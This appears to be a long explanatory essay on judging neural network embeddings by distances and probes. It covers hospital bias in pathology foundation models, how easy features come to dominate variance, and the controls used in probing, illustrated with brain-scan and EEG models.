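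*Representational similarity analysis* compares two systems, such as a network and a brain, whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions and different meanings. A researcher shows both systems the same inputs and computes, within each system, the distance between the vectors for every pair of inputs. With 100 images, this gives two lists of 4,950 distances. If the lists are highly correlated, the two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar.

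### Hospitals in pathology embeddings

Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides, which many hospitals now scan. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, so the same tissue can look more purple or sharper in one hospital than in another. Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on small tiles from these scans, mostly without labels.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten of these models on 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection. The tiles covered five cancer types and five medical centres. Each cancer type came from a different organ, so the task amounted to recognising the organ. For each tile they found the 50 nearest neighbours among the others, and defined the *robustness index* as

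R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts added up over all tiles. Suppose that a breast tile from hospital A has these five nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Organ | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | breast | A |
| 2 | colon | A |
| 3 | breast | A |
| 4 | colon | A |
| 5 | breast | B |

Three neighbours share the organ and four share the hospital, so the index for this tile is 3/4 = 0.75. In de Jong and colleagues' dataset, two tiles picked at random have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a hospital, so random embeddings would score about 1. A score below 1 means the hospital influences closeness more than the cancer type does.

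Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. A logistic regression on Phikon-v2's embeddings named the centre correctly for 99% of tiles and the cancer type for 83%. With a version of Virchow2, accuracy for cancer type was 79%, so the less robust model had the more accurate probe. De Jong and colleagues question whether such accuracy would carry over to a new hospital, since it may depend on features of the centre. They don't report keeping tiles from the same slide together when they divided the data, and if they didn't, this may have raised all these accuracies.

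They also examined tiles that a nearest-neighbour classifier assigned to the wrong cancer type. Some of each tile's neighbours must have that wrong type. They restricted this analysis to the two cancer types with data from all five centres, so if hospitals had no influence, about one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

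One possible objection is that a trained probe would learn to ignore the hospital. De Jong and colleagues tested this by comparing the errors of nearest neighbours and logistic regression. Logistic regression was more likely to misclassify tiles that nearest neighbours had misclassified because of the hospital. This suggests that the hospital affects trained probes too, but some tiles show little that identifies the organ, and both methods would get those wrong.

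### A stricter count

The original index has a weakness. Neighbours that share both the organ and the hospital count on both sides of the ratio, which pulls it toward 1. Let B be the number of neighbours that share both, T the number that share only the tissue type, and H the number that share only the hospital. The original index is

R = (B + T) / (B + H)

If 40 of a tile's 50 neighbours share both its tissue and its hospital, one shares only the tissue and nine share only the hospital, R is 41/49 = 0.84. That looks close to balanced, although nine of the ten neighbours that share only one of the two share the hospital. The tile's own slide moves R even closer to 1, because it supplies up to nine neighbours that always share both.

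PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, leaves out the neighbours that share both and uses

RI = T / (T + H)

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.1 in the example with 50 neighbours and 1/3 for the five neighbours in the table. For the same neighbours, a score above 1 on the old scale corresponds to a score above 0.5 on the new one. PathoROB combines three collections with 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarizes PathoROB's results, 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher.

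An average over three collections can hide very low scores. In July 2026, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens) compared 20 models on each collection separately. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node tissue with and without tumour from two hospitals, the index ranged from 0.01 for Phikon to 0.84 for GenBio-PathFM.

A nearest-neighbour classifier on Phikon's embeddings still distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 95.5% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), even though Grisi and colleagues excluded neighbours from the same slide, so the embeddings do encode the tumour. Most of a tile's nearest neighbours share both its hospital and its tissue class, and the index does not count these. Phikon's embeddings seem to form groups by hospital and, within each hospital, by tissue. Such embeddings work well for classifying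 a tile as long as the labelled examples include tiles from the same hospital.

The index can depend on a minority of the tiles because it is computed from only a few of each tile's neighbours. In Camelyon it used eleven, but for a typical tile, the first neighbour that shared only its tissue or only its hospital was about the 149th nearest. As a result, only 10–46% of tiles contributed to the index, depending on the model.

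A model doesn't have to recognise disease well to get a high score, either. Grisi and colleagues included a network trained on ordinary photographs, which scored 0.56 on Camelyon and beat twelve of the twenty pathology models. It was worse than all of them at recognising tumours, and it was also poor at recognising the hospital. Across the pathology models, those whose nearest neighbours identified the hospital more accurately tended to score lower on the index, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

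#### Measuring the margin

Grisi and colleagues propose a measure that gives every tile a score. For each tile, they find the five nearest tiles with the same tissue from another hospital, at an average distance d_T, and the five nearest with different tissue from the same hospital, at an average distance d_H. The margin is

(d_H − d_T) / (d_H + d_T)

The margin is positive when tissue affects closeness more than the hospital does, and negative when the hospital affects it more. Virchow2 had a median margin of 0.20 on Camelyon, so for a typical tile the misleading neighbours were 1.5 times as far away as the helpful ones. Hibou-L had a median of −0.44, with the misleading neighbours about two-fifths as far away as the helpful ones. Thirteen of the twenty models had a positive median. Virchow2 still had a zero or negative margin on 13% of tiles, and in every model the tenth of tiles with the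 lowest margins had a negative average.

The margin also predicts how trained probes behave. This is the best evidence that distances matter even to people who never use them directly. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise tissue while gradually strengthening the association between tissue and hospital in the training data, from none to complete. They tested the probes on data without this association. Models with larger median margins lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 in the three collections. The correlations were weaker (0.64 to 0.85) on hospitals absent from the training data.

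Holstege and colleagues' account of the penalty on large weights may explain this. When tissue and hospital predict the label equally well, the training data give no basis for choosing between them, and a penalized probe relies more on the one with more variance. The older index predicted the losses about as well as the margin did, so the finding doesn't depend on the new measure.

### Changing the distances

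Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten models to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. Their average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. They did not publish the training method. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* described an open method, SPECTRA, and applied it to seven models. The table gives the average PathoROB index for ten models from the two studies.

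| Model | Original | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow | 0.82 | – | 0.89 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | – |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.60 | – | 0.89 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | – |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

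SPECTRA trains the distances directly. It uses tissue samples that a laboratory stained with 13 protocols and scanned with seven scanners, so the same spot appears in many versions. Each training step uses tiles of 900 spots in two versions. For each tile in one version, training pulls the tile of the same spot in the other version closer and pushes the other 899 away. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so neither can help identify the match.

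In a test with stains and scanners held out from training, the nearest of 256 candidates was the matching tile more than 99% of the time when only the scanner differed, up from 75–98%. When only the stain differed, the figure rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The test used the same tissue as the training, so it shows that the models can handle new stains and scanners, but not whether they can handle new tissue. The gains in the PathoROB index are also somewhat inflated, because the team used that index to choose which version of each model to keep.

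Fine-tuning can greatly change the overall geometry of embeddings, as Filiot and colleagues' results for Phikon-v2 show. Before fine-tuning, the first principal component of the model's Camelyon embeddings separated the hospitals by scanner. Clusters matched the hospital with an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match) and matched tumour status with an index of 0.00. After fine-tuning, the indices were 0.01 for the hospital and 0.67 for tumour status, although none of these hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning data.

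Linear probes perform almost equally well on average before and after fine-tuning, even though the clusters suggest that only the fine-tuned model encodes tumours. Filiot and colleagues also ran THUNDER, a benchmark with 16 tile classification datasets. Averaged over their ten models, the linear-probe score rose from 83.2 to 83.3 out of 100, while nearest-neighbour classification gained 0.6 points and classification from a few labelled examples gained 0.8. In the SPECTRA study, the largest gains for a single model were 1.7 points with a linear probe, 3.5 with nearest neighbours and 5.5 with a few examples. Fine-tuning therefore helped most with methods that rely most on distance, and changed little for a linear probe with enough labels. THUNDER does not isolate the effect of changing hospitals, where linear probes might gain more.

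On one THUNDER dataset drawn from TCGA, SPECTRA lowered accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of model and classification method, by five points on average. In TCGA, hospital and cancer type are closely associated, so the original models may have scored well by recognising the hospital. The fine-tuned models may also have lost useful information about the tissue, and the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

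### A feature can matter without taking up much space

The main objection to judging a model by distances comes from experiments in which researchers knew exactly what a network computed. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report two unrelated features, an easy one (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1).

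The networks learned both features perfectly, including on new data, and computed each answer as a weighted sum of the values in the same last embedding. A linear probe on that embedding could therefore read out either feature without error. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the embedding's variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

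This share is the R² of a regression that predicts the *embedding* from the feature, the reverse of a probe. For a feature that is 0 or 1 equally often, it equals

|m₁ − m₀|² / (4 × total variance)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average embeddings for the two values. Suppose the total variance is 100, the two features take 50 and 5, and the remaining 45 is unrelated to either. Two inputs that agree on both features then have a typical distance of √90, or about 9.5. If they differ only in the hard feature, the distance is 10.5, and if they differ only in the easy one, it is 17. A nearest-neighbour search would reliably return inputs with the same easy feature, and would be much less reliable for the hard one. The earlier two-feature ship example makes the same point, since a trained probe was almost always right about a target that took up 5% of the variance.

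#### Effects on maps and comparisons

In a plot of the first two principal components, the embeddings formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature made no visible difference. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature, but its accuracy was at chance for the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components. Training on more easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components.

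Representational similarity analysis went wrong in a similar way. Networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one, because the easy feature dominates the list of distances. In some comparisons, two networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance gave much the same results as ordinary distance.

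These findings suggest that when a study compares a network with a brain, a high similarity score may show only that both respond strongly to the same simple features. The score is weak evidence that they solve the harder parts of a task in the same way.

#### Why the easy feature dominates

Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes. One is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. When they trained networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more.

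The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1, a network could compute "at least one" and "both", and answer yes if the first holds without the second. It could instead compute "x without y" and "y without x", and answer yes if either holds. The first method gives the same intermediate results whichever input is 1, while the second distinguishes those two cases but gives the same intermediate results for "neither" and "both". The two methods therefore place inputs at different distances from one another, and a network that mixes them spreads the hard feature over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues both trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance related to its inputs, the gap disappeared.

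Features present in half of the training examples also took up more variance than features present in a tenth, and in transformers that reported several features in sequence, earlier ones took up more. In some image networks, shape took up more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. So we cannot correct for the effect just by assuming that the dominant feature in an embedding is easy to learn.

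### Computing with encrypted information

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) add *homomorphic encryption* as an extreme example of how much representation and computation can differ. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A company could send encrypted salaries to an outside server, which would add them up and return an encrypted total. Only someone with the key could read the salaries or the total. Such schemes can perform any calculation built from additions and multiplications, and every intermediate result stays encrypted.

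In such a system, two encrypted copies of the same number can be as far apart as copies of two different numbers. Looking at principal components or nearest neighbours would not show what the server is computing, even though its answer is correct. A system can therefore use information systematically without representing it in any recognisable form.

The example counts against linear probes as much as against distances, because good encryption defeats both. It also shows only what is possible. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push real networks toward simpler representations. A pathology model is unlikely to encode tumours this way, and the 95.5% accuracy with Phikon shows that Phikon does not.

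A more realistic problem is that, in ordinary networks, the stretching of embeddings that Lee and Kondor considered may completely change the nearest neighbours without changing the network's outputs or what a linear probe can read. Distances therefore cannot measure only what a network computes.

### Where distances are the right evidence

Defenders of geometry can accept most of this but still argue that the dominance of some features is more than a distortion, because it affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found this effect themselves when they trained new classifiers on the frozen embeddings, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well, and tested them on data where the two features disagreed. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weak predictors, but relied more on the easy one when both were strong. Similarly, the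 pathology probes built on embeddings dominated by the hospital were the quickest to use the hospital as a shortcut.

Distances are therefore the right evidence about any method that uses distances, such as a search for similar ship clips or a classifier with a handful of examples. They also help predict which of two confounded cues a probe will learn. If neighbours from *different* hospitals share a disease, the model clearly encodes something about the disease, in a form that a classifier can learn from few labels.

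Embeddings that group by hospital may still encode the disease in directions with little variance, or they may not encode it at all. A linear probe trained on data from several hospitals and tested on data from another can help to distinguish these cases. If the probe detects the disease reliably, reweighting the existing features may be enough to fix the search; otherwise, the laboratory may need a different model.

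## The view that a probe score means little without controls

Suppose a probe still recognises the disease when someone tests it on a new hospital. The model's training may have had nothing to do with that success. Critics of probing point to four possible explanations for a high score:

- The network learned to represent the property during pretraining, the training it received before anyone probed it.
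- The architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) makes the property easy to read even with random weights.
- The property was already easy to read from the input.
- The probe learned the task from its own labelled examples.

One can tell these apart by rerunning the probe with different labels, an untrained copy of the network, or no network at all. In the ship-noise study, BEATS outperformed averaged loudness, which involves no network. But the study didn't include an untrained copy of BEATS, so we can't tell whether training helped.

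### Did the probe learn the task?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from its ELMo embedding. ELMo is an early language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence.

Their *control task* keeps the sentences and the embeddings but replaces the labels. Each distinct word is randomly assigned one of the 45 parts of speech and has that label wherever it appears, so "run" might always count as an adjective and "the" as a verb. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Memorising improves test accuracy because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

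| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on real grammatical labels and more than twenty points higher on memorising meaningless ones. Its high score on the real labels is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, although the linear probe also memorised a good deal. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

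Hewitt and Liang also put untrained layers on top of ELMo's basic word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech reached almost the same accuracy on these layers (96.3%) as on ELMo's trained second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was much lower (20.6 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained layers mostly identified words and assigned each its usual part of speech, while the trained layer provided information about grammar itself. This is plausible, but the control task measures how well a probe *could* memorise words, and a probe trained on the real labels may not have done so.

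*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. The control cannot show much about a model's training, since random layers on top of trained word vectors still had a selectivity of 20.6.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which reads out parts of speech by prompting the language model, scored 74.5% on random labels, less than twenty points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. Control tasks are based on the assumption that the embeddings contain nothing about the random labels, so that accuracy on them reflects only what the probe has learned. But the embeddings identify the word, and the word determines the label. Hewitt and Liang's results show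 that accuracy on random labels depends on the embedding as well as the probe. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random labels with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with its second and 75.7% with the untrained layers.

The idea carries over to other tasks if one first identifies what a probe could exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas studied written reasoning, where embeddings from early in the reasoning led to a right answer more often than later ones, so a probe might have detected only position. They therefore shuffled the real labels among embeddings at the same position, which is the restricted shuffle described earlier for ships and seasons, with position as the confounder. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in LLaMA and 0.26 in Qwen, so they detected more than position.

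### Should a probe be allowed to learn?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the worry about probes that learn the task. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring the mutual information between a property T and an embedding R. No probe can extract more information than there is, so

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss)

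A better probe gives an estimate closer to the true value, so there is no reason to prefer a weak one. In their view, learning the task and finding the structure in the embeddings are the same thing.

They also object to rewarding selectivity. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that maps words to labels, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. But people who know a language have memorised much of it, including which words are articles.

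Their definition has an awkward consequence, which they accept. By the data processing inequality, the embeddings cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always get different embeddings, the embeddings contain exactly the same information as the sentence, whether or not the network has learned anything, so a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the model.

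Pimentel and colleagues measured how much an embedding adds to a simpler source of information. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In English, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and a probe on BERT left 0.23. BERT did better at part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits, compared with 0.23 for fastText. For the grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the total entropy.

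The Turkish result should be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's embedding of a word also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues used deep probes and tried 50 settings for each estimate, but still could not extract everything with the data available. How hard information is to extract evidently matters in practice, and they call for a better definition of that difficulty, naming Xu and colleagues' usable information as a possible one. The disagreement is therefore largely about what a probe should measure. The best available probe is the right choice for measuring the total information in an embedding, but the theory already gives that answer. To find out what training made easy to read, a researcher has to limit the probe in some way and compare its score with a control.

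Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of extraction directly. Imagine that one person has the embeddings and their labels, another has only the embeddings, and the labels must be sent in as few bits as possible:

1. The sender transmits a small first batch of labels without a probe, which costs log₂K bits per label for K classes.
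2. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent and continue until none are left.

The total number of bits is the *description length*, which is shorter when a probe needs fewer examples to learn the property well.

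A neural-network probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors predicted random labels more accurately (96.3%) than real parts of speech (93.7%). Each word always has the same random label, but its part of speech can depend on the sentence, as with "love". The real labels had the shorter description length, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On another collection of text, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.8% accurate with trained ELMo and 95.7% accurate with randomised upper layers, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Description length still needs such comparisons, since a figure of 192 kilobits means little on its own.

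In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue that randomising the labels and randomising the embeddings are equivalent ways to choose a good probe. The two controls are not interchangeable for determining where a property comes from, and the next two studies show why the untrained network is worth running separately.

### Recognising the hospital from a brain scan

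In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) asked how well frozen models reveal where a brain scan was taken. The scans came from two collections for autism research, ABIDE-I (546 people at six sites) and ABIDE-II (989 people at fifteen sites). The main comparison used six ABIDE-II sites that had not contributed to ABIDE-I. Sites differ in their scanners, their settings and the people they recruit.

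Rahbar compared three versions of the SwinUNETR network: one trained on about 41,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, one trained on CT scans, and one with random weights. At each of five depths, Rahbar averaged the network's output over the whole image, which gave vectors of 48 numbers at the first depth and 768 at the last. Rahbar then trained linear probes on 70% of the people to predict site, sex, age and autism diagnosis, and tested them on the rest. The main results are averages over 50 random splits.

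Six sites are harder to guess than two sexes, so Rahbar corrected the accuracy for chance:

d = (A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here K is the number of categories and A is the accuracy averaged over them. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. With six sites, a score of 0.948 corresponds to an accuracy of about 96%. For age, the score is R².

As a raw-input control, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 points and gave the 1,728 brightness values directly to the probe. This control used 331 of the ABIDE-I participants and a single split of the data, and did not include diagnosis. In the table, the site scores for the three networks come from the deepest layer.

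| | Site, ABIDE-I | Site, ABIDE-II | Highest score for sex, age or diagnosis at any depth, ABIDE-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain scans | 0.948 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Pretrained on CT scans | 0.926 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Untrained | 0.956 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Shrunken image, no network | 0.95 | – | 0.33 |

Given the bottom two rows, the natural conclusion is that the scans themselves contain information that identifies the hospital, and the networks preserve it. Without those rows, one would conclude that pretraining on brain scans teaches a network to recognise hospitals. Untrained networks of two other designs also scored above 0.9 on average. Adjusting the embeddings for age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score, so recorded differences between the participants explain little of it. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, might explain more.

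In the untrained network, the site score on ABIDE-I rose from 0.68 at the first depth to 0.96 at the last. A rise with depth is therefore not enough to show an effect of training, though it looked like one in Alain and Bengio's image networks. Longer vectors may account for some of the increase on ABIDE-I.

The results for age seem to have a different explanation, which is that random layers made age easier to read. Halfway through the network, all three versions predicted age with an R² of roughly 0.4, compared with 0.07 for the shrunken image. But shrinking also discards fine detail, so a sharper image might have done better without any network. Random layers also do not help with everything. Rahbar used five random layers to process measures of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. The site score fell from 0.81 to 0.36, and R² for age fell from 0.51 to about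 0.

#### One split and fifty

Rahbar also tested whether pretraining helped with sex, age or diagnosis, comparing two pretrained models with the untrained network at five depths, for 30 comparisons in all. On a single split of the people, a pretrained model was ahead by at least 0.05 in five comparisons. The largest gap was for autism diagnosis, where the model pretrained on brain scans scored 0.241 and the untrained network scored 0.084. Averaged over 50 splits, that gap shrank to 0.023. A pretrained model was then ahead by at least 0.05 in only one comparison, while the untrained network was ahead by that much in nine. Someone who reported only the best result from one split could easily have concluded that pretraining helps to detect autism.

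#### How far the result goes

The absence of a clinical benefit is weak evidence against pretraining. All the models predicted the clinical targets poorly, and Rahbar acknowledges that the comparison might have missed a real advantage. Testing a target known to benefit from pretraining would have shown whether the method can detect such an advantage. Rahbar also tested only two pretrained models, both of the same design.

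The site result is stronger, but it depends on how the scans were prepared. To match what users typically feed a frozen model, Rahbar did not remove the skull, correct uneven brightness or align the heads to a common template. Some of the site information in the shrunken images may therefore be as simple as the head's position in the frame. More careful preparation might lower the raw-image score and change the comparison between trained and untrained networks.

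Because the scans contain the site signal, someone has to remove it deliberately, which Rahbar also tried. If pretraining had created the signal, better training data might have prevented it.

### Dementia and seizures in EEG

An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested five networks pretrained on EEG recordings: LaBraM, EEGMamba, CBraMod, REVE and BIOT.

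With each model, a linear probe perfectly separated an 88-person dementia dataset from 1,187 recordings made at a Korean hospital (an AUROC of 1.000). When the dataset labels were shuffled, the average AUROC fell to about 0.5. Zare had filtered and scaled the two datasets differently, which could have made them easier to separate, but the score for REVE was still above 0.999 after both were processed the same way. The datasets also differ in equipment, patients and diagnoses, and the result does not show which of these differences the probe detected. Nor does it show whether pretraining played any part, because Zare reports no untrained or raw-signal control for this test.

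The controls on the clinical tasks are more informative. The table compares pretrained networks with untrained copies and with the best handcrafted features Zare tried for each task, such as signal strength in different frequency bands. All figures are AUROCs.

| Task and network | Pretrained | Untrained | Handcrafted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not (REVE) | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia (REVE) | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.671 |
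| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia (BIOT) | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.671 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy (BIOT) | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia, Korean hospital (REVE) | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.736 |

#### The Korean recordings

On the Korean task, the five pretrained networks scored between 0.527 (LaBraM) and 0.677 (BIOT), while a basic set of handcrafted features scored 0.734. REVE scored higher with random weights than with its pretrained weights in each of three runs. The dataset does not identify patients, so recordings of the same person may be in both the training and test data. On 172 test recordings that the dataset's creators marked as free of such overlap, the handcrafted features still scored higher than REVE, 0.717 to 0.565.

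This is weaker evidence against pretraining than it seems, because the frozen networks received the Korean signals in volts, without rescaling. In the other clinical tasks, Zare rescaled the signals to a standard deviation of 1. EEG voltages are typically tens of microvolts, so the inputs were numbers like 0.00002. A network trained on signals of ordinary size may handle such small inputs badly, whereas random weights are not tuned to any particular size and the handcrafted features hardly depend on the unit.

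Another of Zare's experiments fits this explanation. Zare adapted REVE to Western recordings by training a small number of extra weights, then probed it on the Korean recordings in microvolts. It scored 0.707 after adaptation with the correct diagnoses and 0.704 with shuffled ones, compared with 0.568 for the frozen network. The correct diagnoses seem to have contributed almost nothing, so the improvement must have another source. The unit is one possible source, but the probe and other settings also differed. Rescaling the Korean signals and repeating the frozen comparison would show whether the unit was responsible.

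#### Where pretraining helped

The seizure task used recordings of 23 children with epilepsy. The probe had to distinguish four-second segments recorded during a seizure from other segments of the same recordings, and it was always tested on a child absent from its training data. Pretrained REVE scored 0.793, and three untrained copies averaged 0.691. Random combinations of the raw signal gave 0.505, and shuffled labels gave 0.502. REVE beat chance by 0.29. The untrained architecture can account for about 0.19 of that, and pretraining added the other 0.10.

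Zare nevertheless does not count this as a success, because the proposed standard requires a network to beat the strongest handcrafted features by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance. REVE led them by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 11.2, which includes zero. No task met the full standard.

That standard is sensible for a hospital deciding whether to replace its current method, but too strict for testing whether pretraining taught the network anything, because a network can learn something useful that experts had already built into their features. The comparison with untrained copies tests this, and on seizures it clearly favours pretraining. The comparison with handcrafted features was also not entirely fair to either method. Zare's scaling removed the overall strength of the signal, which may be a useful sign of a seizure, so the handcrafted features could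 not use it. REVE received wrong electrode positions for 12 of the 18 channels.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What changes | What an equally high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Each word or other repeated item gets a random label | The probe could have reached its score by memorising |
| Untrained network | The weights are random | The score did not require pretraining |
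| Raw input | There is no network | The score did not require a network |

If the real score clearly beats all three, the best remaining explanation is that pretraining made the property easier to read. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, call a property "emergent" only in this case, and merely "decodable" if a probe can read it. Their probes had to find who did what to whom in a sentence, and were scored by F1, which combines how much of the right answer the probe found with how much of its own answer was right. Across four small language models, untrained networks scored 24–26, frozen pretrained ones 36–45, and fully retrained ones 45–66. The word vectors could still adapt in both the untrained and the frozen networks, so that cannot explain the gap of 12 to 19 points between them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a sharper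 contrast from a search for individual numbers in language models' embeddings that have a readable meaning. The search found no coherent ones in untrained copies of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral.

A control is useful only if it is strong enough. REVE distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.828, which beat basic handcrafted features (0.806) but not a richer set (0.835). *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model has already seen a benchmark's questions, calls for the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the sets of questions. A simple classifier of this kind counts short sequences of letters, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026).

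Untrained networks vary too, so one random copy may not be enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper recommends testing probe results statistically against randomised networks. In its own analyses, this test eliminated some findings and made others much smaller. The paper also suggests randomising only part of a network, or using a copy saved early in training, to find out which part or stage of training matters.

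A model that fails one of these controls may still be useful, because the comparison covers only one property and one probe. Rahbar notes that the brain-scan models still do well at outlining brain structures, the task they were designed for, but does not report how an untrained network does at this, so it might do as well. Even when accuracies tie, the probe may need more labelled examples in one case than in the other, as the description lengths for ELMo showed.

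Site information is also not harmless just because the scans already contained it. A probe for autism can exploit the hospital just as easily whether pretraining, the architecture or the scan made the hospital readable. Similarly, an engineer who wants to recognise ships may not care whether BEATS's score comes from its training or its architecture, as long as the score stays as high in a new harbour. The raw-input control matters more to that engineer, because if averaged loudness scored as well as BEATS, the task would not need a network of 90 million parameters.

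## The view that only information the model uses counts as encoded

Controls can show that training made a property easier to read from a network, but not that the network uses that information. The noise of a ship's engine reveals how fast the engine is turning but does not drive the ship. Some philosophers and neuroscientists, and many people who study language models, think that probes often pick up information the network doesn't use. They hold that a network encodes a property only if information about that property affects what the network does.

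Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three things researchers may mean by calling an internal state a representation. They may mean that the state carries information, that the information is in a form a later stage could use, or that a later stage actually uses it. A linear probe can show at most that the information is usable. For example, many neurons in a monkey's brain carry information about which way dots on a screen are moving. Part of the evidence that one area, MT, represents this motion comes from experiments in which scientists changed the monkey's judgement by altering MT's activity.

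The main argument for the view is that people use representations to explain behaviour. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. A probe might well read "verb" from the embedding, but the explanation is right only if that information affected the classification.

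### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built tasks for which a chosen property was useless. They took MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used in the retraining experiments, and kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help a network decide whether one sentence followed from the other. They trained one network on these pairs and, for comparison, another of the same kind on an equally large sample of the whole collection. They then froze both networks and trained a small nonlinear probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing is right half the time.

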